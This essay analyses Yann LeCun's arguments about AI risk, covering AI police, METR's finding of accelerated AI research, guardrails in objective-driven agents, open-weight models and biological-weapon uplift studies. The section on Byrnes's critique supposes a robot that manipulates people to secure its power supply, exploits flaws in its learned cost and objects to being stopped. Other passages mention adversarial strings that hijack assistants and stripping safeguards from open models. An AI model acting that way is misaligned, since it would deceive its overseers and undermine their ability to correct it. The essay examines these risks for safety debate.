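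Matching an attacker's intelligence does not always help the defender. Researchers designed one of the Covid-19 vaccines within days of getting the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing it took most of a year. Even if the designers had been much cleverer, the trials would still have taken months. A rogue AI system that released a virus would have the advantage of moving first, however clever the AI police were.

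LeCun told Fridman that in "the history of the world" progress in one place always brings a countermeasure. "Mostly yes," Fridman replied, and brought up nuclear weapons, where it mattered who built them first. LeCun answered that AI would have no Manhattan Project because progress would be continuous. That addresses who gets a head start, but it doesn't address whether a countermeasure will exist. Eight decades after the Manhattan Project, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Governments rely instead on deterrence, which works only on an opponent that fears retaliation.

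The assumption that the police will not share the rogue's faults is easy to overlook, and LeCun's own two-engine airliner is a good illustration. Take a ten-hour flight on which each engine has one chance in 50,000 per hour of stopping, with an airport three hours away. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing one and then the other before landing is roughly

$$\frac{2\times 10}{50{,}000}\times\frac{3}{50{,}000}\approx 2.4\times 10^{-8}$$

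or about one in 40 million. In 1983, though, an Eastern Air Lines jet leaving Miami lost all three of its engines, because mechanics had left the same oil seals off every one. The crew managed to restart one and landed safely. Regulators later restricted the same mechanic from doing the same work on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft before a long flight over water.

AI systems could easily fail together in this way. Companies train them by similar methods on much the same text, and thousands of products may be built on one set of open weights, as LeCun hopes. If the police and the rogue are built on the same model, they may share the same flaw. A defence that used several independently developed systems would be better, but somebody would have to require it.

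LeCun also argued that AI assistants would protect people from manipulation. Fridman had asked about an AI so convincing that a government could use it as a weapon. LeCun imagined one built by Vladimir Putin's government to influence American voters. He said it would never speak to the voters, only to their AI assistants, which would be at least as smart and would recognise the message as a scam. An assistant would then hide the message from its owner, as a spam filter does with junk email.

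LeCun's idea that AI assistants could block messages from hostile systems, as email filters block spam, is one of his better ones. Another precedent is Facebook's use of AI against hate speech, which he strongly defended in his interview with TIME, though critics have attacked its record. Such filters are useful even when imperfect. If a hostile system sent one message a day to 200 million people and assistants blocked 99.9 per cent, about 200,000 would arrive each day, too few to change many elections. But if the aim were to trick a single engineer at a power company into giving up a password, 200,000 would be more than enough.

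An attacker could also target the assistant itself, using the random strings of characters that LeCun said could get past an LLM's training. An attacker who found such a string would not need to persuade the voter, because they would control the assistant that filters the voter's inbox. LeCun expected future assistants to have a more controllable design, so his filter depends on that design succeeding.

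### Is progress slow enough?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the best evidence so far on whether people will have as much time to correct mistakes as LeCun expected. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's comparison of the past year's progress on benchmarks with that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

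METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current speed-up in progress. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, although AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. The evidence comes from one company and mostly from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

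None of this shows that superintelligence will arrive as an event. A company that improves its models twice as fast may still be taking small steps, so LeCun's claim could still be literally true. He could add that progress on well-specified tasks doesn't bring machines closer to understanding the physical world, which he thinks they fail to do. But the time between steps is shrinking, and research on world models also involves a lot of programming and experimentation that AI can speed up.

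Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, set out what a doubling would mean. Capabilities grow through additional computing power and through better methods, at rates *g<sub>c</sub>* and *g<sub>m</sub>*. If only the methods speed up, by a factor *x*, then doubling the total requires

$$g_c+x\,g_m=2(g_c+g_m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=2+\frac{g_c}{g_m}$$

If the two contribute equally, *x* is 3. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their own work by some factor speeds up discovery by only about the square root of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes *x* to be 2 to 3, so AI must make researchers' labour four to nine times as productive. Her guess for the present is about ten, because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had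 informally reported about twelve.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If she is right, a safety review that takes a month now would have to keep up with nearly a year of research at the old pace. AI can also speed up safety work, and LeCun's argument depends on it speeding up that work at least as much. But some corrections depend on regulators, courts and factories, which AI may not speed up nearly as much. At the doubling rate METR reported for task length, models would become able to manage tasks nearly 50 times as long in the 20 months it took to make the blade inspections compulsory.

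Cotra's more dramatic conclusion, that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, depends on the speed-up continuing to cause further speed-up. METR found nothing that would prevent this, but one year of data cannot show that it will happen.

The assessment is also relevant to LeCun's belief that nobody would get far ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only when one counts models that Anthropic has not released. Rivals may still catch up once they know what is possible, as LeCun said. But if the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month lead is now twice as large in capability as it used to be.

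Even noticing the change took time. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its research, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, nearly four months after that date. The delay did no evident harm, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

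## Could the objective-driven AI he proposed be made safe?

LeCun expected engineers to keep correcting AI guardrails until they worked, but the systems they were meant for did not exist yet. He had conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that LLMs "are not controllable", so his case for safety depended on a different design, which he called objective-driven AI. Its objectives could include guardrails that would penalize harmful actions or rule them out.

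LeCun (2022) described the design at length in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The proposed agent would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, then plan its own actions. LeCun called the paper a statement of his vision, credited almost all of its ideas to earlier researchers, and thought that getting the full system to work would probably take many years.

### The parts of the agent

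A perception module uses signals from cameras and other sensors to estimate the current state of the world. An actor proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and the actor revises the actions to lower the total cost. Once it has a good plan, the agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

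Engineers call this loop model predictive control, and LeCun told Fridman that they had planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s. A rocket engineer can write down the equations of motion, but LeCun's agent would have to learn its own model of a world with kitchens, traffic and people.

The cost has two parts. Designers write the first, the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. LeCun put the agent's basic drives here, such as a kind of pain when a robot's joints are overloaded, a kind of hunger when its battery runs low, curiosity, and pleasure in human company. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", which is close to what he later called guardrails. The second part, the critic, is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, because simulating the distant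 future step by step takes too much computation.

So even a hard-wired guardrail would partly depend on a learned component, the critic. If the agent simulates ten seconds ahead, the intrinsic cost can register a collision five seconds away, but only the critic can account for harm that would come next week. LeCun hopes that a hierarchy of world models will eventually predict further ahead in less detail, but he told Fridman that nobody knew how to train one for planning.

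### Learning to predict

LeCun said that he and his colleagues at FAIR had spent about ten years training networks to predict video in full detail, and that the networks never learned good representations. When a camera turns towards an unseen part of a room, no network can predict what the carpet there will look like, so training one to try is wasted effort.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let *x* be the part of a video that the system has seen and *y* the part that comes next. An encoder network turns *x* into a list of numbers, *s<sub>x</sub>*, that summarises it, and another encoder does the same for *y*. A predictor network then tries to work out *s<sub>y</sub>* from *s<sub>x</sub>*, without ever having to draw the carpet. Some things remain uncertain even in a summary, such as whether a car approaching a fork will go left or right, and an extra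 variable *z* stands for these. The energy of the pair is the prediction error under the most favourable choice of *z*:

$$F(x,y)=\min_z D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x,z)\big)$$

Here *D* measures the distance between two summaries, and low energy means *y* is a plausible continuation of *x*. For planning, the predictor also receives an action, such as a turn of the steering wheel, and predicts what would follow.

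Training a JEPA can fail through what researchers call collapse, in which both encoders produce the same numbers whatever the video shows. Every prediction is then perfect and the energy is always zero. One remedy is to show the system wrong continuations and train it to give them a high energy, but LeCun warned that the number of wrong examples needed might grow exponentially with the size of the summaries. He prefers to train the encoders to keep as much information about the video as possible, while making the summaries easy to predict and limiting what *z* can carry, because *z* could otherwise contain the answer.

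A JEPA therefore tends to discard what it can't predict. This is sensible for the details of a carpet, but whether a toddler will run out from behind a parked car is also hard to predict, and a guardrail can penalise only what remains in the summary. LeCun suggested adding outputs that train the network to keep information relevant to a class of tasks. This could help, provided the designers know beforehand what will be relevant.

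He also uses the word "energy" for the cost of a state or an answer, and this is the quantity the agent minimises when it decides what to do. For a question in text, he told Fridman, a network would give a number near zero to a good answer and a larger number to a bad one. The system would start with an abstract representation of an answer, *h*, and keep adjusting it:

$$h\leftarrow h-\eta\,\nabla_h E(x,h)$$

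where *x* is the question, *E* the energy and *η* the size of each step. Every step moves *h* in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, and a hard question can have more steps than an easy one.

### Guardrails as costs

The cost in the 2022 paper is a weighted sum of terms. If one sorts those terms into the task and the guardrails, the planning rule is

$$a^*_{1:T}=\arg\min_{a_{1:T}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,C(\hat s_t)+\sum_i w_i\,G_i(\hat s_t)\Big],\qquad \hat s_t=\mathrm{Pred}(\hat s_{t-1},a_t)$$

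The agent looks for the series of actions *a* with the lowest total. For each predicted state *ŝ<sub>t</sub>*, *C* is the task cost, *G<sub>i</sub>* measures how badly the state violates guardrail *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that guardrail's weight.

This has an advantage over the usual way of making LLMs safe. Developers train an LLM on examples of good and bad answers and hope the training carries over to new prompts. An objective-driven system would check each new plan against its guardrails before acting, and engineers could change a guardrail without retraining the world model. LeCun told Fridman that developers already train networks to rate an LLM's answers, and that using such ratings for planning would be much more efficient than using them to adjust the LLM.

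Suppose a delivery robot can cross a playground or go round it. Crossing has a task cost of 2, but the world model predicts harm of 1, and the guardrail against harm has a weight of 10, so the total is 2 + 10 × 1 = 12. Going round has a task cost of 5 and no predicted harm, so the total is 5 and the robot goes round.

In this version the guardrail is a penalty, and a penalty can be worth paying. If roadworks raised the cost of the long route to 13, the robot would cross the playground even though it correctly predicted the harm. A constraint that the planner may never break works differently:

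$$\text{minimise }\sum_{t} C(\hat s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_i(\hat s_t)\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } t$$

With a limit *ε* below 1, no amount of time saved can justify crossing. If both routes are too harmful, the robot stays where it is. LeCun's weighted sums are penalties. But he also told Fridman that a minimum set of guardrails could "guarantee" that a system was not dangerous, which sounds more like a constraint.

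Even a strict constraint on predicted states applies only to the robot's predictions, so the robot may still hurt somebody if those predictions are wrong. If *ε* were set to zero, the robot would never leave the depot, because a cautious world model will predict some tiny chance of harm for nearly every action. Engineers can enforce limits on motor commands much more reliably. A motor limited to walking pace keeps the robot slow whatever the world model predicts, though a slow robot can still do harm.

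### Three ways to choose the wrong route

The example shows how differently the same robot can go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Score of the short route | Score of the long route | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 | 5 | Long |
| The guardrail leaves out this kind of harm | 2 + 10 × 0 = 2 | 5 | Short |
| The world model predicts harm of 0.1 instead of 1 | 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3 | 5 | Short |
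| The search finds a route whose harm a learned cost misses | 12 | 5 | A third route, scored at 1 |

If the designers wrote a guardrail against injuring people but forgot about dogs, better predictions will not stop the robot from injuring a dog. Somebody has to notice the omission and rewrite the guardrail. If the guardrail is right but the prediction is wrong, the robot needs a better world model, or at least one that estimates its own uncertainty.

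LeCun told Fridman that a planner could fail in either way, because its objective did not reflect what one really wanted or because its world model was inaccurate, as when a cyclist misjudges whether the bike is about to fall over. He would use reinforcement learning to correct either problem. He also recommended a kind of play, in which a machine explores situations it understands poorly without real danger. This should work well for bicycles and kitchens, but it is harder to see how a machine could safely practise for a disaster that nobody has experienced, since a simulation of it would contain its makers' mistakes.

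LeCun proposed another defence against bad predictions, which is to consider several possible futures and penalise plans whose cost varies a lot between them. Suppose the world model thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of harm of 1 on the playground and a 90 per cent chance of none. The short route then costs 12 or 2, with an average of 3, so a planner that looked only at the average would take it. But the variance is

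$$0.1\times(12-3)^2+0.9\times(2-3)^2=9$$

and if the planner adds half of that to the average, the short route scores 7.5 and loses. This is a good answer to a world model that knows it is unsure. It does nothing when the model is confidently wrong, because a model that sees only one possible future has no variance to add.

The last row of the table shows the most troubling case. Suppose the third route has a task cost of 1 and true harm of 5, so its score should be 51, but the learned cost omits the harm. Such errors may be very rare. If they affect one plan in 1,000, a planner that picks plans at random will almost never pick an affected one. A planner that compares 5,000 different plans has a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one, and a more thorough search raises that chance. Because the harm is missing from its score, that plan may well look like the best of all.

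OpenAI researchers measured the effect in LLMs in 2022. They had an LLM write many answers to a prompt and selected the one that a learned rating network scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the selected ones first got better and then got worse by the standard the network was meant to imitate. LeCun told Fridman that such rating networks are "very similar" to the objectives he wants to use for planning, so he has reason to expect the same problem.

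### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes (2023), who works full-time on alignment, argued in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's paper leaves the hardest part of safety undone. Alignment here means giving a machine motives that its makers would be happy with. Byrnes pointed out that the intrinsic cost determines the agent's ultimate goals, yet LeCun described it in a few vague sentences and never said how to program it.

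Some of the drives LeCun did suggest could make the agent harder to control. If it is driven to avoid a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to manipulate them or secure its own supply. This is instrumental convergence again. Designers could leave out this hunger drive, but curiosity is harder to remove because the agent may need it to learn. LeCun wanted it to give the world model varied experience.

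The paper also mentions friendlier drives, such as taking pleasure in human joy and disliking human pain. Byrnes had to guess how a programmer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The designers train a network to imitate these ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The robot could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It could also make films of happy people and adjust the textures until the network produced an extremely high rating, and it would then have a reason to object if anyone wanted to stop the film.

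In these cases, search exploits a learned cost. Byrnes thought this could happen with the rating network, which has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and with the critic, which has to score plans unlike any the agent has tried. He saw some promise in the obvious fix, penalising unfamiliar plans, but could not turn it into a workable proposal, since a machine that avoids everything unfamiliar will also be bad at learning and inventing.

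LeCun never proposed this rating scheme, as Byrnes acknowledged. The assistants LeCun described to Fridman two years after the paper could probably work without a hunger drive, because a machine that does one job at a time and then stops has less need to secure future electricity. But a guardrail against hurting people must still recognise when a person is being hurt, in every situation the planner can simulate. Byrnes's main objection applies to that guardrail as much as to a drive for empathy.

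One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that LeCun's cost module would receive summaries from perception and the world model, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease one problem but would create others. He said people would have to label lists of numbers they might not understand, and the meaning of those numbers could change as the world model kept learning while the frozen cost stayed the same. Another reader suggested training a network to predict text and video, then using it to estimate how a person would feel. Byrnes considered such initial training normal good practice but did not think it addressed the difficult part.

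In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov (2023) suggested changes to the architecture that might address the criticisms. But he considered the problem of plans that exploit mistakes in the critic unsolved even in humans. He recommended that agents reason from scientific theories instead of intuitive guesses, and that people and machines keep working to agree on those theories. He fairly called these possible responses rather than solutions, since nobody could install them as a guardrail.

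LeCun does not claim to have a complete solution either. He told Fridman that there would be no "silver bullet" for designing guardrails and no mathematical proof that a system was safe. He and Byrnes agree that the problem is open, but disagree about when it must be solved. LeCun would build the machines, see what goes wrong and improve the guardrails. Byrnes compared the project to engineering a new intelligent species, and said that researchers should stop all other work on it until they know how to make the species care about people. Otherwise they might discover, and perhaps publish, a way to make capable and selfish machines before they knew how to make friendly ones. There would then be no good AI to serve as LeCun's AI police.

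LeCun is right not to promise a mathematical proof of safety, since nobody has one for airliners either. But his method depends on noticing failures, and a plan that exploits a mistake in the cost module is hard to notice because it gets an excellent score. Byrnes's demand for a halt is severe, given that LeCun expected the design to take many years. Some researchers could work on the world model while others work on the cost module, which Byrnes invited LeCun and his colleagues to work on with him.

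### Can anyone change the guardrails?

LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or external modification, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If a machine could rewrite its own guardrails, they would not reliably constrain it.

This fits poorly with the rest of his case, which since the 2019 Facebook debate has relied on people correcting a machine's objective when it proves wrong. The most charitable reading is that neither the agent nor a stranger may alter a running machine's cost function, but its makers can replace it in the next version. One reader who replied to Byrnes interpreted the paper similarly, taking "fixed" parts to be ones that change very slowly and carefully. That would allow corrections, as long as the makers still control the machine and can get it to accept the new version.

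The configurator creates another difficulty because, in the paper, it sets the weights of the intrinsic cost terms so that the agent can focus on different goals at different times. A guardrail isn't really fixed if the configurator can reduce its weight to zero. LeCun warned that adjusting the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the agent's drives, including the "safety guardrails", hard to control. He did not say which adjustments would be simple enough to be safe, and he called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. Designers could prevent it from changing the guardrails' weights, which seems the sensible choice, but then they would have to decide in advance how much weight safety should get in every situation.

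Quick reactions could bypass the guardrails. Planning takes a lot of computation, so LeCun wanted the agent to train a faster network to imitate the actions that planning had produced, much as a learner driver eventually stops thinking about the pedals. The fast network goes straight from the perceived state to an action, without using the world model or the cost. Even if every plan it learned from satisfied the guardrails, nothing checks its actions in a new situation. LeCun criticises LLMs for the same weakness. A designer could check each quick action against the guardrails before the agent takes it, but this would lose some of the speed.

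LeCun also told Fridman that open models could carry a basic set of guardrails that everybody would accept, and that communities could add their own. Keeping the guardrails in a separate module would make them easier to inspect than behavior spread through billions of parameters. It would also make them easier to remove, since someone who had downloaded the whole system could look for the relevant weights and set them to zero.

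### What the experiments have tested

Researchers have now built part of the design. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, reported training a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video. The model correctly classified 77.3 per cent of clips in a motion-recognition test and beat earlier systems at anticipating what a person in a kitchen would do next. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms and records of their movements.

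They tried the result on arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. A person gave the system a picture of the goal, and the system looked for actions whose predicted outcome resembled it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T})=\big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s,z)-z_g\big\rVert_1$$

where *s* is the position of the gripper, *z* the summary of the current image, *z<sub>g</sub>* the summary of the goal image and *P* the predictor. The arm made the first movement, looked again and planned again. In three tests of reaching for a point, it got the gripper to within 4 centimetres. For picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them somewhere else, Meta gave success rates of 65 to 80 per cent, though from only a few dozen attempts.

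These are good results for so little robot data, and they support LeCun's belief that a machine can learn to predict and plan largely by watching. But to move an object, the arm also needed pictures of two intermediate stages, and it switched from one picture to the next after a set number of steps. LeCun's full agent is supposed to work out such stages itself.

The system was also more like its rivals than his interviews might suggest. He had told Fridman that it was wasteful to generate many candidates and select the best, but Assran and colleagues planned in roughly that way. They sampled many series of actions, kept the best and sampled again near them. Their predictor is also autoregressive, because it feeds its own predictions back in to look further ahead. They added a step to the training to keep errors from accumulating, which is the problem LeCun considers unfixable in LLMs. The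 system also corrects errors by looking at the real table after every movement, but this can't undo damage a movement has already done.

The experiment did not test guardrails. Its energy has only one term, the distance from the goal, and lacks the guardrail terms (*w<sub>i</sub>G<sub>i</sub>*) in LeCun's proposal. The goal picture gives some accidental protection, because a cup knocked over on the table would make the scene look less like the picture. Damage would not count if it happened outside the camera's view or left no visible trace at the end.

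However, the planner could not consider any single action that would move the gripper more than about 13 centimetres. Assran and colleagues imposed this limit because the model had seen few large movements and might predict them badly. The limit is a small, working example of keeping a planner to the kinds of action its model knows, an idea that Byrnes found hard to develop. Such a restriction hardly hinders an arm moving a cup across a table, since the arm can take several short steps, but it would be a much greater hindrance in a machine that people wanted to use for inventing things.

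A year later, the survey *World Models* (2026) cited the same robot results as evidence for JEPA and described the approach as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. Other researchers have tested safety costs with different kinds of world model. SafeDreamer, a system published in 2023, learned to steer simulated robots to their goals while almost entirely avoiding marked hazards. That is encouraging for the part of LeCun's plan in which a machine predicts harm and avoids it. But during training, the simulator labelled exactly which states counted as harmful, and a robot that has to avoid hurting people in a real street or kitchen will get no such labels from its surroundings.

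## What did he regard as the greater danger?

LeCun's main worry about AI was that a few companies would control it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he called the concentration of power through proprietary systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". He said this was why he had been so vocal, and sometimes "a little sardonic", in arguments about AI.

LeCun's ranking of the dangers depends on his other arguments. Anyone who thinks extinction by AI is about as likely as extinction by asteroid, as he did in Toronto, will put almost any social problem above it. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could agree with everything he said about corporate power and still worry more about extinction. The ranking therefore adds no evidence against existential risk, but it explains why he thought the warnings were harmful as well as wrong.

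### From smart glasses to open models

His argument began with a forecast that people would soon do nearly everything online through AI assistants. He mentioned Meta's smart glasses, which can already tell the wearer about a monument, and expected search engines to turn into conversations. The assistants would become "the repository of all human knowledge", so it would matter a great deal who made them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026. LeCun's forecast looks sound so far, although that figure doesn't show that people get most of their information from AI.

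He also argued that no assistant can be neutral. Fridman had brought up Google's Gemini, which had drawn a black George Washington and refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. LeCun said that a big company has to avoid offending large numbers of customers, and that whatever it does to satisfy one group will look like bias to another. He did not blame the politics of Google's engineers. He thought bias was "in the eye of the beholder" on everything except indisputable facts.

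Democracies deal with bias in newspapers by having many papers instead of a single fair one, and LeCun wanted a variety of AI assistants for the same reason. But only a few companies can afford to train a base model, the general-purpose model that others adapt for particular uses. He concluded that some of the best base models had to be open, so that any company, government or group of citizens could fine-tune its own version.

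He gave three examples. He said the French government would not accept three companies on the American west coast controlling its citizens' "digital diet", however good their intentions. A founder of the Indian technology company Infosys was funding a project to make Llama 2, an LLM whose weights Meta had published, work in all 22 of India's official languages. Moustapha Cissé, a former FAIR researcher, was working on LLMs in Senegal's local languages so that people there could get medical information, because doctors are scarce.

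Only the French example is about power. The other two show that outsiders will do useful work that a company in California might never do. By Meta's figures, nearly 90 per cent of Llama 2's training text was in English. Enabling such work is a good reason to publish weights even if the companies are perfectly trustworthy.

The weakest step in LeCun's argument is the one from variety to open models. Several competing closed assistants would also offer some variety, and their makers can let customers fine-tune them. LeCun could answer that the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time, while nobody can take back downloaded weights. But adapted versions inherit a lot from the base model. According to dig.watch, in Geneva in 2025 he envisioned a future dominated by one or two open platforms. If so, a few organisations would still choose the training data behind most people's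 assistants.

Fridman worried that voters on the left and right would each pick a model that agreed with them, which might divide people even more. LeCun replied that there had to be some limits, as there are to free speech. That answer addresses extreme content but not division. Still, LeCun was right to care about control, because the assistant he imagined, which hides Putin's propaganda from its owner, could also hide anything else.

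### How a safety warning becomes a threat

LeCun said that people who wanted AI "under lock and key" because terrorists might use it were working against this future. He argued that if governments followed their advice, only a handful of companies would have the best models and would control what everyone else read and heard. In his view, then, even a sincere safety warning could do serious political damage. Fortune (2023) reported that he also opposed plans, supported by OpenAI and Microsoft, to require licences for training very large models.

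He gave the Ottoman Empire as an example of the harm done by holding a technology back, saying it had banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI had told him that one purpose of the ban was to protect the powerful calligraphers. Historians disagree about the extent of any such ban. Even if the story is accurate, people who fear an engineered pandemic are not protecting a trade, and a regulator can require tests before a model's release without banning anything.

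LeCun's argument works best against a general and permanent policy of keeping models closed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* accepts that open weights help research and widen access, but rejects a simple choice between open and closed. A government could allow the release of most models and block only those that fail a particular test. Whether any model should fail depends on how much it would help an attacker, and much of that debate has been about biological weapons.

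### Does an LLM help anyone build a biological weapon?

Fridman suggested asking whether an LLM made the job any easier than a Google search would. LeCun said studies seemed to show it didn't. He didn't name them, but two well-known ones had come out in January 2024.

In one study, RAND, an American research institute, recruited 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack. All of them could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. RAND concluded that the LLMs of the time "did not measurably change the risk". The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested biology experts and students on finding the information an attacker would need. GPT-4 gave them "at most a mild uplift", too small an effect to be conclusive.

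Neither study justified saying flatly that LLMs don't help. Walsh (2024) reviewed both that March in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that small samples can miss real differences. OpenAI's results would have counted as statistically significant without a correction that made the test stricter. RAND had added a team with a lot of LLM experience, and it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND took this to mean that the choice of people mattered more than access to an LLM. Both studies covered only planning and finding information, so they could not test LeCun's other point, that the laboratory work is the hard part.

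The leading companies became much less reassuring in 2025. In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that, without precautions, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to provide "novice uplift", meaning they would help people without expertise do dangerous things. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards that year. Bengio and colleagues write that the companies had not shown that these models would meaningfully help a novice, but could not rule it out. In the same review, they describe a test in which o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at solving problems with virology procedures. They call the earlier studies small and quickly outdated, and the real-world risk still very uncertain.

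*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided the best test of LeCun's point about laboratories. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves a series of procedures relevant to making viruses. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had the best LLMs of mid-2025. The LLM group usually got further through the steps, and pooling all the tasks suggested that an LLM made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

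This result supports LeCun, with reservations. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The models tested are also well over a year old. The effect was much larger on biology problems that people can solve at a computer, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found novices with LLMs about four times as accurate as those without. LLMs now help beginners with some biology tasks, but as of mid-2025 the laboratory was still a serious obstacle for them.

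It is less of an obstacle for people who already have the skills. In September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. Research that could support a weapons programme may have a legitimate purpose, so these cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they show that a test on beginners covers only part of the problem.

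LeCun also argued for calm by telling Fridman that not even countries used biological weapons, because they couldn't protect their own populations. But the Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War. The risk of harming one's own side may deter most governments, but it won't deter a group that doesn't care whom it kills. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, which supports LeCun's view of how hard the work is. The cult later released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, which shows that some groups are willing to kill indiscriminately.

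No single official measure can settle how much help current models give. EU law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that providers' methods and baselines vary so much that the results are hard to compare. The latest independent assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), describes OpenAI's model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump.

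### Guardrails that anyone can remove

The minimum guardrails LeCun wanted in open systems would protect honest users from accidents. Developers already train some open models to refuse harmful requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open model, refuses or steers away from 88.9 per cent of such requests. But an attacker can retrain a downloaded model, and Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove many existing safeguards from open models. Objective-driven systems would have the same weakness.

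A company that keeps its weights private has more control over how its model is used. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off, the model rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused them all. Anthropic could block the scientists in September because it was running the service they used. Neither company could have done this with copies on other people's machines. The Centre for Future Generations says open models "cannot be contained" after release.

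LeCun argued in Geneva that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine it. Fortune (2025) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called the debate about open source a "red herring" because LLMs are opaque even to someone who has the weights. Amodei is right that billions of parameters can't be read like ordinary source code, but researchers can still run experiments on open weights that a closed service would not allow. The bigger problem for LeCun's argument is that finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

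Closed models are not secure either. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. It also put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Keeping a model closed may therefore delay open access to its capabilities by only some months. A defender of LeCun could argue that so short a delay doesn't justify giving a few companies so much power. A critic could reply that a few months are valuable if governments use them to improve their defences.

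Developers of open models can also argue that a release should be judged only by how much risk it adds to what is already available. LeCun's comparison with a search engine follows the same reasoning, except that the baseline would now be the open models people can already download. If every new open model gave 20 per cent more help than the last, ten releases would multiply the help by

$$1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$$

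even though no single comparison looked alarming. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without any LLM, would show the whole increase.

Developers can reduce the conflict between openness and safety by leaving dangerous biological data out of training, so that an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just removing the model's refusals. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also check what their customers order. Bengio and colleagues discuss both measures, but caution that many safeguards have had little testing. Checking orders fits well with LeCun's own argument, because if the physical work is the hardest part of making a weapon, the supply of materials is a good place for guardrails.

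### Why did he think others warned of doom?

In 2024 LeCun attributed much of the alarm about AI to an instinctive fear of change. He pointed to past claims that electricity would kill everyone and that train passengers would be unable to breathe above 50 kilometres an hour, and recommended the Pessimist Archive, a website that collects such warnings. The site is a good reminder that confident alarm can be foolish, but a collection of failed warnings leaves out the ones that came true, such as those about asbestos. Fear of the unfamiliar is also an odd explanation for Hinton's and Bengio's alarm, since they helped invent the technology.

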